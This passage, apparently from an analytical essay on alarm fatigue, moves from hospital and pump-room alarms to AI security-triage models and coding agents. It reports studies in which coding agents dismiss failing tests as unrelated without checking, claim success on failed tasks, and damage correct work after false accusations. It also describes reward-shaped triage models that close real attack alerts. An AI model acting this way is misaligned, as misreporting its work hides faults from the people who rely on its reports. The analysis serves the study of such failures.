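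Matching also does worse when the errors differ in cost. Call the share of alarms that a person answers q. Using the precision p, the loss averted L and the cost of responding C from the cost-loss rule, the average gain per alarm is

q × (p × L − C)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on q. If it is positive, answering more alarms increases the gain, so the person should answer all of them. If it is negative, answering an alarm reduces the gain on average, so the person should answer none. Answering only some alarms is never better than both answering all and answering none.

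In the pump room, where a check costs $30 and about 1 alarm in 56 is real, an operator who checks every alarm gains about $289 per alarm. An operator who matched their checking rate to the detector's precision would check one alarm in 56, gain about $5 per alarm, and miss 98% of the leaks the detector caught. The matching rule performs badly here because it leaves out both L and C.

Some behavior that looks like matching may be wiser than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the person can't tell one alarm from another. A nurse who answers 26% of critical alarms does far better by picking the longest ones from the sickest infants than by picking at random. Answering a few alarms from a distrusted sensor also provides some feedback, and people may not have enough attention to answer every alarm. But these reasons would make the response rate equal the precision only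 by coincidence.

In four experiments with 256 people, Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms, with precision from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants couldn't check an alarm against anything else. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most participants followed one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second, participants could look at the underlying data, but doing so took time away from another task. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, but the benefit depended on how much other work the participants had.

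Being able to check alarms against other information might also explain why the cry-wolf effect doesn't appear everywhere. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues found no sign that false conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, had made air traffic controllers neglect real ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they don't have to judge an alert by its track record alone.

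People can also make the opposite mistake and respond to alarms they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that participants only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging.

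### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's results suggested that trust in an alarm has two parts. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. A pilot complies with an icing alert by descending when it comes on, and relies on it by not checking the wings while it is off.

Compliance with an alarm should depend on its precision, while reliance on its silence should depend on how likely a hazard is when it is silent. Raising the alarm's threshold usually improves precision but makes a hazard during silence more likely. At the pump-room detector's normal threshold, only 1.8% of alarms are real, so the operator has little reason to believe any one of them. But the chance of a leak during a silent hour is only about 1 in 9,500, so the operator can safely get on with other work. If the designer raised the threshold until half of the alarms were real, the operator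 would have good reason to believe each one. But the chance of a leak during a silent hour would rise to about 1 in 1,450, which is hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 chance with no detector.

False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Operators who expect false alarms may respond late when the alarm sounds. If they expect it to miss problems, they have to keep checking the instruments throughout the shift, which takes attention from everything else.

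Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms, because systems that miss hazards appear to be harmful. Setting the system to give four false alarms for each miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. The pump room has about 500 false alarms for each miss, so this result doesn't show that people would tolerate that many.

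The two aren't completely separate. Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments that support the separation, but also three, from 2007, 2009 and 2013, in which effects spilled over from one to the other. That seems plausible, since an operator who has walked to the pump room for nothing forty times may decide that the whole detector is broken and stop trusting its silence as well. On the figures above this would be a mistake, because a detector that sounds too readily is less likely to miss a real problem, which makes its silence better evidence that nothing is wrong.

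Weak compliance also changes what the person who raises the alarm should do. In the evacuation model by Rigos and colleagues, an authority pays a fixed cost for each evacuation order, whether or not anyone obeys. The authority should issue the order only if

chance of a threat > (cost of one person leaving + fixed cost / chance that the person obeys) / loss averted if the person leaves

Suppose the order costs $1,000 and the worker's figures are the same as before ($200 to leave, $1.485 million averted). If everyone obeys, the authority should order an evacuation whenever the chance of a threat is above about 1 in 1,240. If only one person in ten obeys, the threshold rises to about 1 in 146. When most people ignore orders, the authority therefore has a reason not to issue them for threats between those two probabilities, and the few people who would have obeyed get no warning either.

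### Tiredness, habituation or a sensible estimate

Tiredness alone can't easily explain why nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute when the average was seven minutes, or why Dutch nurses came three times as often for one type of alarm as for another, because a tired nurse would be slower to answer every alarm. There is some evidence that tiredness contributes. Responses in Philadelphia slowed a little with each hour of a shift, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists physical and mental fatigue among the influences on response time in that study. But by the end of a shift a nurse has also had more time to learn which patients' alarms are false, which could also explain the slowing.

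Habituation means that people respond less to a sound as it is repeated, whatever the sound means. Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death, around 2010, that looks like an example. A patient's monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, yet nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. If this was habituation, the staff had stopped noticing the alarms rather than judged them false.

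Habituation should depend on how many alarms a person hears, not on how many are real. In hospitals the two numbers usually rise together, so the 2015 recordings can't separate their effects. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues help a little, because they raised precision by making faults more common. With the same detector, more faults mean more alarms, so the people who heard the fewest alarms probably ignored the largest share of them. Habituation should produce the reverse. But these were short laboratory sessions, so they are weak evidence about someone who has heard the same tone for ten years.

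The third explanation is that people estimate how likely an alarm is to matter and respond accordingly. This fits most of the measured behavior, including the priority given to unstable infants, the near-optimal response times that Getty and colleagues found, and the Swedish staff's practice of letting only low-severity alarms wait. The Philadelphia researchers similarly concluded that their nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. The explanation also fits the faster responses of first-year nurses, who have had less time to learn that most alarms are false, although new staff may just be more cautious.

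People can estimate an alarm's precision well and still respond to the alarm poorly. The students who matched their response rate to the precision, for example, had learned it quite well but used it badly.

On balance, the recordings and experiments suggest that discounting is mostly learned and that tiredness adds a small delay. Habituation could still matter in the worst cases, because a person who no longer hears an alarm can't judge whether to respond to it.

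These explanations have different consequences for machines. Software doesn't tire, so replacing the nurse with a program would solve the problem if tiredness were the only cause. Software doesn't get used to a sound either, but its designers can build in an equivalent, such as a filter that lowers the priority of repeated messages. Learned discounting is the hardest to escape, because software that adjusts to past results also learns to discount unreliable alarms, perhaps faster than a nurse, and may do so more strictly.

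Answering all or none of the alarms is better than matching if the estimate behind that choice is right. If the estimate is wrong, the agent can miss every hazard. Suppose that a quarter of a sensor's alarms are real and that every alarm is worth checking. A person who matches will check a quarter of the alarms, catch a quarter of the hazards, and keep seeing evidence that the sensor works. An agent that has wrongly concluded that the alarms aren't worth checking will catch none of the hazards and see no such evidence.

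The nurses in these studies also had information from outside the alarm system. They knew each patient's diagnosis, could look at the traces, and were often already in the room when an alarm sounded (for about a third of critical alarms in the Dutch unit). This let them discount oxygen alarms for one infant with chronic lung disease without discounting them for the infant next door. A program that receives only a list of alarms and their outcomes has much less information, and is more likely to discount the sensor for every patient.

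## Security triage models that learn to close alerts

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers for intruders. It gets far more alerts than it can read, and almost all of them are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large center where only about 1 alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. Some centers now use a triage model to decide which alerts to close and which to pass to a person. If the model closes a real alert, analysts may never look at it, and the attack can continue.

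In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company to count the attacks lost this way, modeling it on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The company has 200 employees and 343 computers, and produces about 415,000 log entries a day. Canale planted 26 types of attack in the logs, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

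The company's alerts pass through three stages. Detectors read the log entries and raise signals. A fusion step combines the signals about each person, device or service, using a formula to discount them, and raises an alert when the combined risk is high enough. A triage model then decides, without a fixed formula, whether to close the alert or pass it on.

### A budget of ten false alarms a day

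Canale ranks each method's alerts from highest score to lowest and evaluates the method by the share of attacks it finds before its false alarms exceed ten a day. This limit represents how much attention analysts can give to alerts, but it counts only false alarms, even though real alerts also take time to review.

The simplest detectors are signatures, which compare each log entry with 29 known bad patterns. They find 73% of the attacks if somebody reads every alert, but they also raise 4,640 false alarms a day, or about three a minute. An intruder who opens a command shell on a production machine can match the same pattern as an engineer who is repairing it, and a signature has no context for ranking one above the other. If the scores carried no information, the budget of ten false alarms a day would be used up in about three minutes. In practice, signatures find none of the attacks within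 that budget, and only 1% with a budget of 100 false alarms a day.

| Method | Attacks found if analysts read every alert | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Fusion with a mild discount for frequent signals | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Fusion with a strong discount | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Strong discount, with exceptions for known harmless activity | 63% | 11 | 63% |

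### Weighting signals by rarity

The fusion step treats each signal's weight as a separate chance that something is wrong:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each bring the risk to 0.75. The risk halves every six hours. An alert goes out when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals support the alert or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

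The strong discount sets the weight by how often the rule behind the signal fires:

weight = score / (1 + firings a day / 10)

A rule that fires once a day keeps 1 / 1.1, or 91%, of its score. A rule that fires 300 times a day keeps 1 / 31, or about 3%. If both start with a score of 0.8, a signal from the rare rule has a weight of 0.73 and raises an alert by itself. A signal from the frequent rule has a weight of 0.026, so it would take 47 of them in quick succession to bring the risk to 0.7.

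The mild version also discounts frequent rules, but it divides a rule's score by one plus the logarithm of how often the rule fires, so a rule that fires 300 times a day keeps about 15% of its score. Moving from the mild discount to the strong one cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, and fusion still found 62% of the attacks.

This works because frequency is a rough stand-in for precision. If a rule catches a fixed number of attacks a day, its precision is inversely proportional to its total firings, and for a busy rule, so is its weight. Calculating the weight doesn't require checking any alarms, so the formula avoids the one-sided feedback that traps an agent learning from its own checks. But the formula has no separate term for the loss averted, so a rule that fires often gets a low weight even if the attack it detects would be disastrous.

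Canale found such a failure with new malicious programs. One signal in the simulation marks any program that the company's computers have never run before. Fusion found 70% of the attacks that used a new malicious program when employees installed no new harmless software, but only 5% when 300 new harmless programs arrived each working day. The signal still marked the malicious programs, but it lost nearly all of its weight because new programs had become common.

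The number of false alarms hardly changed, from 38.0 a day to 38.5, so a team that watched only its workload would have noticed nothing. The signal still had some value. With 24 such attacks in two days, about 1 new program in 26 was malicious, a higher rate than for pump-room alarms. But a team could not check all 300 or so new programs a day, and the formula could not pick out a few of them to check.

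Picking them out requires other evidence. A classifier that read the program files found 95% of these attacks by itself, with 1.6 false alarms a day. Fed into the fusion step, it brought the hit rate back to 93%. But fusion discounted the classifier as well when it fired often. With 3,000 new programs a day the hit rate fell to 75%, and to 49% if developers had also built the harmless programs with tools that the classifier hadn't seen in training. (In that last case the classifier alone would have raised 539 false alarms a day, so the discount had a purpose.)

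Rarity weighting also did badly on one of the most valuable targets in the simulation. Fusion with rarity weighting caught a third of the cases in which an employee's personal job loaded the company's production AI model. A version that passed risk between linked people, machines and data caught at least 93%, though it also raised many more false alarms.

The strong discount keeps the workload steady as a company grows. When the number of people and the amount of traffic both increased tenfold, false alarms rose only from 31 to 34 a day. A related method, which sends severe alarms from running software straight to analysts, found 62% of attacks within the budget at the original size but only 32% at ten times the size, because ten times as much harmless activity was competing for the same few places in the budget.

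The version in the last row of the table adds exceptions. For 12 hours, the system records which rules fire on which people and machines during harmless activity, then suppresses those combinations afterwards. Security teams maintain similar lists by hand. This version found 90% of attacks of the 16 types that existed when Canale finalized the rules, but only 22% of attacks of the ten types written later. The exceptions probably explain only part of that drop, because six of the later types, including bulk copying of databases, barely registered on any detector that fed the fusion step.

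### What language models close

In the third stage, a language model receives each alert, up to 25 of the log entries behind it, and background such as the person's role and usual working hours. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. A "benign" label with a score of 0.7 or higher closes the alert. Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, on a day and a half of alerts. The simulation contained 73 attacks in that time, and the fusion step had detected 39 of them.

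Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to 2.7 for flash-lite and 3.3 for Gemini 4. But they also removed some real attacks from the analysts' queue by closing every alert for them. Flash-lite did this for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did it for 12 (31%). The models closed some real alerts for other attacks too, but those attacks stayed in the queue because they had set off other alerts that remained open.

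Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms over the period, but it also removed 12 attacks. For a team with time to read every alert, that is a good trade only if missing an attack is less than four times as bad as reading a false alert. A team without the time could instead read the highest-scoring alerts and skip the rest. On the same data, reading down the list until ten false alarms a day had gone by would have found 41% of all attacks, more than the 37% that remained after triage by Gemini 4 or the 30% that remained after triage by flash-lite. This comparison slightly favors sorting by score, because the models let through only a third as many false alarms and because it assumes the team knew where to stop.

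Flash-lite gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts when Canale ran it again, so the errors weren't random, and neither model cited log entries that didn't exist. Without the tables of roles, working hours and devices, flash-lite kept only 21% of attacks, down from 30%, and let through no fewer false alarms. A version that could look up further records kept more attacks but let through more false alarms, 18.7 a day for flash-lite.

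The instructions may have contributed too. They said that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, which is true in most security centers, but 57% of the alerts in this simulation were real. A model that relied on that statement would have started with too low an estimate of the share of real alerts. Canale used only one family of prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Recorded logs give similar results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of logs containing an attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated 1,247 alerts using five methods and dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on the method. Attack alerts made up 18% of the total, but the methods escalated only 8.5% to 14% of all alerts, so they would have missed some attack alerts even if every alert they escalated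 had been an attack alert.

Many of these misses followed a search that found nothing. With one common method, the model dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one of its searches returned a record, and 99% when none did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched in the wrong place. Across all five methods, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks, almost exactly the share among all the alerts. The model treated empty searches as a reason to close alerts, even though they were no evidence that the alerts were harmless.

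Asking the model to review its own decisions made them worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. That system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, only slightly more than the share that were attacks. A language model can therefore triage alerts without missing many attacks, at least on this set.

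### A reward that favors closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for triage. Supervised training first taught it to reproduce the correct verdict and evidence for past alerts. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model gave eight answers to each alert, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The simulation supplies the truth about every alert, so any bias here can't come from one-sided feedback.

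Each verdict earned these points, apart from smaller adjustments for citing the right log entries:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being an attack. Closing it earns (1 − p) − p on average, or 1 − 2p. Sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays better whenever

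1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

A model that maximizes this reward will close an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. It will choose review only when the chance is between 40% and 50%, and will answer "malicious" above that.

The threshold is so high because the reward makes a missed attack only slightly worse than a wasted review. Reviewing an alert instead of closing it gains 1.5 points if the alert is real and loses 1 point if it is false. In the pump room, the corresponding ratio was about 600 to 1.

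Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of training to see how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. The test set contained 83 alerts from the omitted types, 170 attack alerts from familiar types, and 159 false alarms. All six reinforcement-learning runs started from the model that had been through one round of supervised training.

| Training | Unseen attack types wrongly closed | Familiar attack types wrongly closed | False alarms closed |
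|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised round | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Two supervised rounds | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One supervised round, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |

Every reinforcement learning run made the model close more false alarms, but also more attacks of both kinds. The increase in closed false alarms was small because the supervised model already closed 89% of them. A second round of supervised training reduced the number of wrongly closed alerts of unseen types by almost two-thirds, and the model still closed 89% of the false alarms.

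Canale measured these closures, but the explanation for them is a hypothesis. The model may have learned that closing an alert earns more reward when the probability of a real attack is below 40%, and it may have assigned unfamiliar attacks the lowest probabilities. Testing this directly would require the model's own probability estimates, but every trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because all of its supervised examples had used that number.

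Canale tested this indirectly by raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5. Closing should then be the better choice only when the chance of attack is below 15%, so the model should close fewer alerts. Wrongly closed alerts of unseen types fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose slightly, from 68% to 70%, in the other.

The mixed result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because GRPO largely cancels the effect of a larger penalty. It subtracts the average score of a group of eight answers from each answer's score, then divides by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose seven answers to an attack alert ask for review and one closes it. The closure scores 1.5 points less than the others under the old penalty and 5.5 points less under the new one, but the spread grows by the same factor, so the adjusted score is −2.47 in both cases. The larger penalty has an effect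 only in groups where the answers earned at least three different scores. A better test would change which verdict the reward prefers.

The results also call for caution because each depends on few updates. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contained any difference in score to learn from. Of the 83 unseen alerts, 56 came from a single type of attack, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency, and these made up most of the wrongly closed ones. Reinforcement learning also helped in one case, cutting wrongly closed attack alerts from 27% to 16% when the model had seen all the attack types in training, although Canale ran this version only once. Canale suggests that the reward may pull every model toward the same rate of closing alerts, whether it starts above or below that rate, but says that the runs don't establish this.

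### Capping needless escalations

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, account for analysts' limited time by requiring that at most 10% of the alerts a model escalates be harmless. They compared three models on 74,909 real alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, half of which its analysts had judged to be threats. One model was trained by reinforcement learning, one looked for unusual alerts, and one looked for alerts unlike past harmless ones.

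A cap of this kind requires 90% precision but sets no limit on how many threats the model misses. The model that looked for unusual alerts met the cap when it escalated 10,487 alerts, 96% of them real, but these included only about a quarter of the threats. Its top 50 alerts also met the cap, since all were real, but they covered only 0.1% of the threats. The cap also leaves out the loss averted. Under it, the pump-room operator could not answer an alarm that is worth $320 on average.

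The reinforcement-trained model seemed to do best, but only when alerts were counted in groups. Many of the alerts looked identical to the other two models, so Ghifiardi and Rachman sorted all 74,909 into 503 groups and ranked the groups. None of the 32 groups that the reinforcement-trained model ranked highest counted as a needless escalation. When alerts were counted individually, only 49.7% of its top 10,487 choices were threats, which is what picking at random would give. Ghifiardi and Rachman consider the count by group more valid because tied scores distort the ranking of single alerts. But analysts open single alerts, so the result is weak evidence that this model would save them time.

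For real alerts, the "truth" is usually an analyst's verdict, which can be unreliable. When three of the company's analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, they escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them, and agreed no more often than chance would predict. A model trained on such verdicts may learn one analyst's habits, including closing too many alerts.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) puts the hard limit on missed threats instead. A language model triaged four kinds of real alerts from a large company, following written instructions that a second model kept revising based on analysts' past decisions. Two existing methods revised the instructions to improve accuracy, whereas REFINE accepted a final version only if the model using it missed none of the threats among 100 past alerts.

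Tuning the instructions for accuracy made the model miss more threats among alerts about suspicious programs, although its overall accuracy rose slightly. In a later period, the model caught 77% of these threats without tuned instructions, but 49% and 58% after tuning by the two accuracy-based methods. REFINE caught 81% of them, and all of the threats in the other three kinds of alert.

REFINE closed alerts more cautiously, which left analysts with more to read. For alerts about stolen login credentials, it closed about 47% of the harmless ones in the later period. One of the accuracy-based methods closed about 93% but missed half of the threats. A perfect record on past alerts is also weak evidence of future performance when those alerts include few threats. The past credential alerts included only eight, and a model that misses 30% of threats would still catch all eight about 6% of the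 time.

### How far the simulation carries over

Canale's simulated company has 200 people and suffers between 35 and 49 attacks a day. Attacks are far rarer at a real company that size, so precision would be much lower. If 1 alert in 10,000 were real, evidence would have to multiply the odds of an attack nearly 7,000 times to raise its probability to 40%, where the reward stops favoring closure. The pump-room alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 18. A well-calibrated model trained with the same reward would therefore close almost every alert, and nearly all of its verdicts would be correct.

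Other features of the simulation make detection easier than it would be in practice. Every system keeps complete logs, and reliable tables connect each device to its owner. The small models were also trained and tested on data from the same simulator. Canale therefore treats the good results as best cases and considers the failures more telling because they appeared even under these conditions. The simulated employees behave far more alike than real ones, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same when Canale made the employees' behavior more varied. The score counts every attack equally, so it doesn't show whether a method missed the attacks that mattered most.

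Canale also ran the detection and fusion stages on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included logins by testers posing as attackers. These looked like the millions of harmless logins by people using a machine for the first time. Detectors raised 32,000 signals a day about first-time logins, and rarity weighting reduced each signal to almost nothing. With no second source of logs to support the signals, fusion raised about three alerts a day and found none of the 169 intrusions. Adding a neural network trained on the pattern of logins produced one correct alert, which covered 19 of the intrusions.

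## Language-model agents that explain warnings away

A coding agent is a language-model agent that edits software, runs commands and tests its own work. When a test fails, the failure is a safety alarm that the code may be broken. The agent can repair the code, ignore the failure, or write down a reason why the failure doesn't matter. A written reason can make it look as if the agent investigated the failure before discounting it, even when it didn't.

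### Failing tests that agents call unrelated

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks. In each task, the agent builds one software feature in two to ten stages, working in a single session and adding to its own earlier code. The first stage might add a command that starts a job, and the second a command that starts the job and waits for it to finish. Hidden tests check the new behavior after each stage, but nobody tells the agent the results or undoes its mistakes, so it has to rely on its own checks to find errors.

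The agents worked through 2,630 stages. The agent's last test passed in about 74% of them, failed in 367 (14%), and had no clear result in the rest. In 321 of the 367 failures, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it. It could have tested this claim by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Three language models sorted the agents' records into these categories, and a human reviewer who hadn't seen their labels checked a sample. The reviewer agreed with the models about why the agent had stopped in 165 of 180 stages, and about the evidence behind a dismissal in 41 of 44 cases. Even Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, the model that most of the team works on, dismissed 44 of its 46 final failures and checked only five of those 44 explanations.

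The agents' dismissals look less careless when compared with the hidden test results. Stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for those that ended on a passing one. Part of that gap could be because harder stages produce more failing tests. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the gap shrank to five percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, it was half a percentage point.

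About 201 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests ended on a failing test, a hit rate of about 15%. About 166 of the 1,326 successful stages did too, a false-alarm rate of about 12.5%. A failing last test therefore multiplied the odds that a stage was broken by only 1.2, compared with 18 for the pump-room alarm.

Agents' tests are weak partly because an agent that misreads a requirement writes the same misreading into its test. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every requirement and ended on a passing test, but failed the hidden tests. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

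Other benchmarks report similar results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents had run tests in nearly all of the 300 failed coding requests it examined. In about 61%, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a stand-in. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service kept its old behavior.

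### Why a correct discount can still be a mistake

The agents were right to treat a failing test as weak evidence, but a weak alarm can still have high precision if the hazard is common. About half of all stages failed the hidden tests, as did 55% of the stages that ended on a failing test. By the cost-loss rule, an agent should investigate such a stage if catching a real fault would save, on average, more than about 1.8 times the cost of investigating.

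Catching a fault early could help a lot, because later stages build on the broken code. Agents passed the next stage's tests for new behavior 70% of the time after a successful stage, but only 23% of the time after a failed one. They noticed an earlier error in only 50 of the stages that followed a failure, but repaired it in 34 of those 50, so finding the fault often leads to a repair.

The same reasoning applies to passing tests, since 47% of the stages that ended on one were also broken. A passing test raised the odds of success by a factor of only 1.1, so it was slightly less informative than a failing one. Yet agents, which heavily discounted failing tests, usually accepted passing ones and stopped.

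The agents also went further than giving failing tests little weight. When they called a failure "pre-existing", they were claiming that the new code had not caused it. An agent could check that claim by rerunning the test on the starting code. This would usually take little of the four hours it had per stage, and the result could change what it should do.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that 70% of the failing tests had already failed at the start of the stage, and that these stages passed the hidden tests at the usual rate of 52.7%. The other 30% would then have to pass only about 28% of the time for the average to be 45.2%. Running each test on the starting code would separate a large group of alarms that mean little from a smaller group in which more than seven in ten stages are broken. An agent that dismisses all the alarms ignores this more informative group too. The same is true of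 any alarm that mixes old failures with new ones.

An old failure isn't necessarily harmless. From the second stage on, the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work, so the test may be failing because of a mistake the agent made in a previous stage. Wang and colleagues traced 73% of the failed later stages at least partly to such inherited defects. To find out whether it caused the failure, the agent would have to run the test, where possible, on the code from before the first stage. The percentages for hidden tests also cover only new behavior, so they don't reflect the value of a failing test that reveals damage to an older function.

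More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent agents from explaining problems away. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announced success when the records showed that the task had failed. Across 9,876 recorded runs on one benchmark, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of false success, at 79%. In its written reasoning, it often justified calling the task complete instead of checking whether it was.

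Agents can also believe a warning too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damaged their own correct work in up to 60% of runs after being falsely told it had caused a later problem. Weaker models tended to confess and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often made it even after recovering evidence that the work was sound. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option questions after reading a prediction from a source that was right 25% of the time, no better than chance. Their answers moved toward the prediction, even when the source was supposedly always wrong.

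So language models don't have one general tendency to discount warnings. A coding agent can finish its task by dismissing a failing test, while accepting an accusation gives the user what they seem to want. In both cases, the agent may be picking the explanation that settles the matter soonest, although these experiments didn't test that.

### Safety rules written from noisy warnings

An agent that turns its explanations into general rules will apply those rules to later warnings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) studies such an agent, using a method called EPO-Safe. In each of three rounds, a language model plans three runs through a small grid and sees a score for each. A second score, hidden from the model, measures how well each run does what the designer really wants. If a step is dangerous, the model receives a warning that identifies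 the step but doesn't explain the danger. It then reviews the three runs and rewrites a short list of rules, which is all it carries into the next round.

The five grids come from a 2017 set of safety tests by Leike and colleagues. Each offers the agent a tempting but unsafe action.

| Grid | Unsafe action | Hidden score, safe route | Hidden score, unsafe route | Final hidden score with 50% false warnings |
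|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Push a box into a corner, where it will stay | 43 | 35 | 35 |
| Off switch | Press a button that stops others from interrupting the agent | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent supervisor | Cross a tile whose penalty is visible only when a supervisor is present | 41 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | Go around the course the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | Take an item worth 5 points that makes most later moves random | 44 | about −4 | 44 |

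The agent usually found the safe route within one or two rounds when the warnings were accurate. If it received no warnings, it could write rules that made things worse. In the side-effects grid, one such rule was never to move away from the goal, which excluded the safe detour.

In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gallego then added false warnings to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the safe steps. These looked exactly like the real warnings, all of which remained. At the 50% level, the hidden score was on average 15% lower than with accurate warnings, a small loss for such a noisy alarm. The entire loss came from two grids, and in both the agent ended with the score of the unsafe route. In the absent-supervisor grid, the score fell from 41 to 17 once at least 20% of safe steps produced false warnings.

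Noise may not have caused all of that fall. In the main experiment, where the warnings were accurate, the same model's three attempts at the absent-supervisor grid ended between 17 and 41, with a median of 25. One of its attempts at the side-effects grid ended at 35. Since the agent sometimes failed in these two grids even with accurate warnings, we can't tell from a few noisy attempts how much the false warnings contributed.

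The strangest result came from the boat race, where the agent kept its perfect score when 10% or more of the safe steps produced false warnings, but ended at −10 when only 5% did. Even if the agent lost nothing on the other four grids at that rate, the average loss would be 30%, twice as large as with 50% false warnings. A run lasts 20 steps, so a 5% rate gives about one false warning per run. Gallego suggests that this was enough to mislead the agent about which moves were dangerous, but too little to make it doubt the warnings. This explanation for a single outlier is plausible but untested.

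### The rule that waits for a second warning

At the higher noise levels, the agent wrote rules for filtering the warnings. One of them was to call an action dangerous only if the same action at the same position had produced a warning in at least two runs. Suppose the agent repeats a harmless step in all three runs, and each time there is a probability p of a false warning. The chance that the step will wrongly count as dangerous is

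3p²(1 − p) + p³

This chance is 0.7% when p is 5%, 2.8% when p is 10%, and 10.4% when p is 20%, so the rule removes most occasional false warnings. But when p is 50%, the chance is also 50%, and the rule would wrongly mark as dangerous half of the harmless steps that the agent repeats. Something else must also have contributed to the good scores at that level. The model may have recognized the grids' odd buttons and items as likely hazards, and Gallego acknowledges that the models already had a good deal of such knowledge. The prompt also included a hint that warnings might occasionally be noisy, which a working agent might not get.

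Waiting for a second warning works best when a hazard stays in one place, the agent meets it repeatedly, and the first encounter does little harm. One example is a box that blocks the same path in every run. The false warnings must also be independent, because a faulty sensor that repeats the same false warning in every run would make a harmless action look dangerous.

The rule fails for hazards that come and go. A hazard present in one run in ten will appear at least once in 27% of three-run rounds, but at least twice in only 2.8%. An agent that followed the rule would therefore dismiss it in about nine of every ten rounds in which it appeared. For a hazard present in one run in 1,000, like the real alarms from sensor B, the agent would dismiss it in 99.9% of such rounds. Because the agent sees only three runs at a time, it also couldn't add up isolated warnings from different rounds unless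 the earlier ones happened to be mentioned in its rules.

In the absent-supervisor grid, a permanent hazard can look intermittent. A warning there marks a gap between the visible and hidden scores. When the supervisor is present, both scores include the penalty for crossing the tile, so there is no gap and no real warning. The supervisor is away in half of the runs, so an agent that crosses the tile in all three runs would get two or more real warnings only half the time. It could still learn from the 30-point penalty in the other runs, but a rule that counts only warnings leaves that evidence out.

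The rule also sets the same standard of evidence for every hazard, however much harm the hazard could do. An agent on a grid can respond to one unexplained warning about a square by taking a path two steps longer to avoid it. If the square might kill the agent, that detour is better than waiting for a second warning. Gallego tested only false warnings, and conjectures that missing warnings would be worse because they leave the agent with no evidence to filter.

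### When a pattern outweighs an instruction

A designer could try to prevent this kind of discounting with a standing instruction, such as "check every gas alarm". But the agent's context, the text it reads before each action, may also contain a long record of alarms that it didn't check. A language model learns from patterns in its context, so the record can compete with the instruction.

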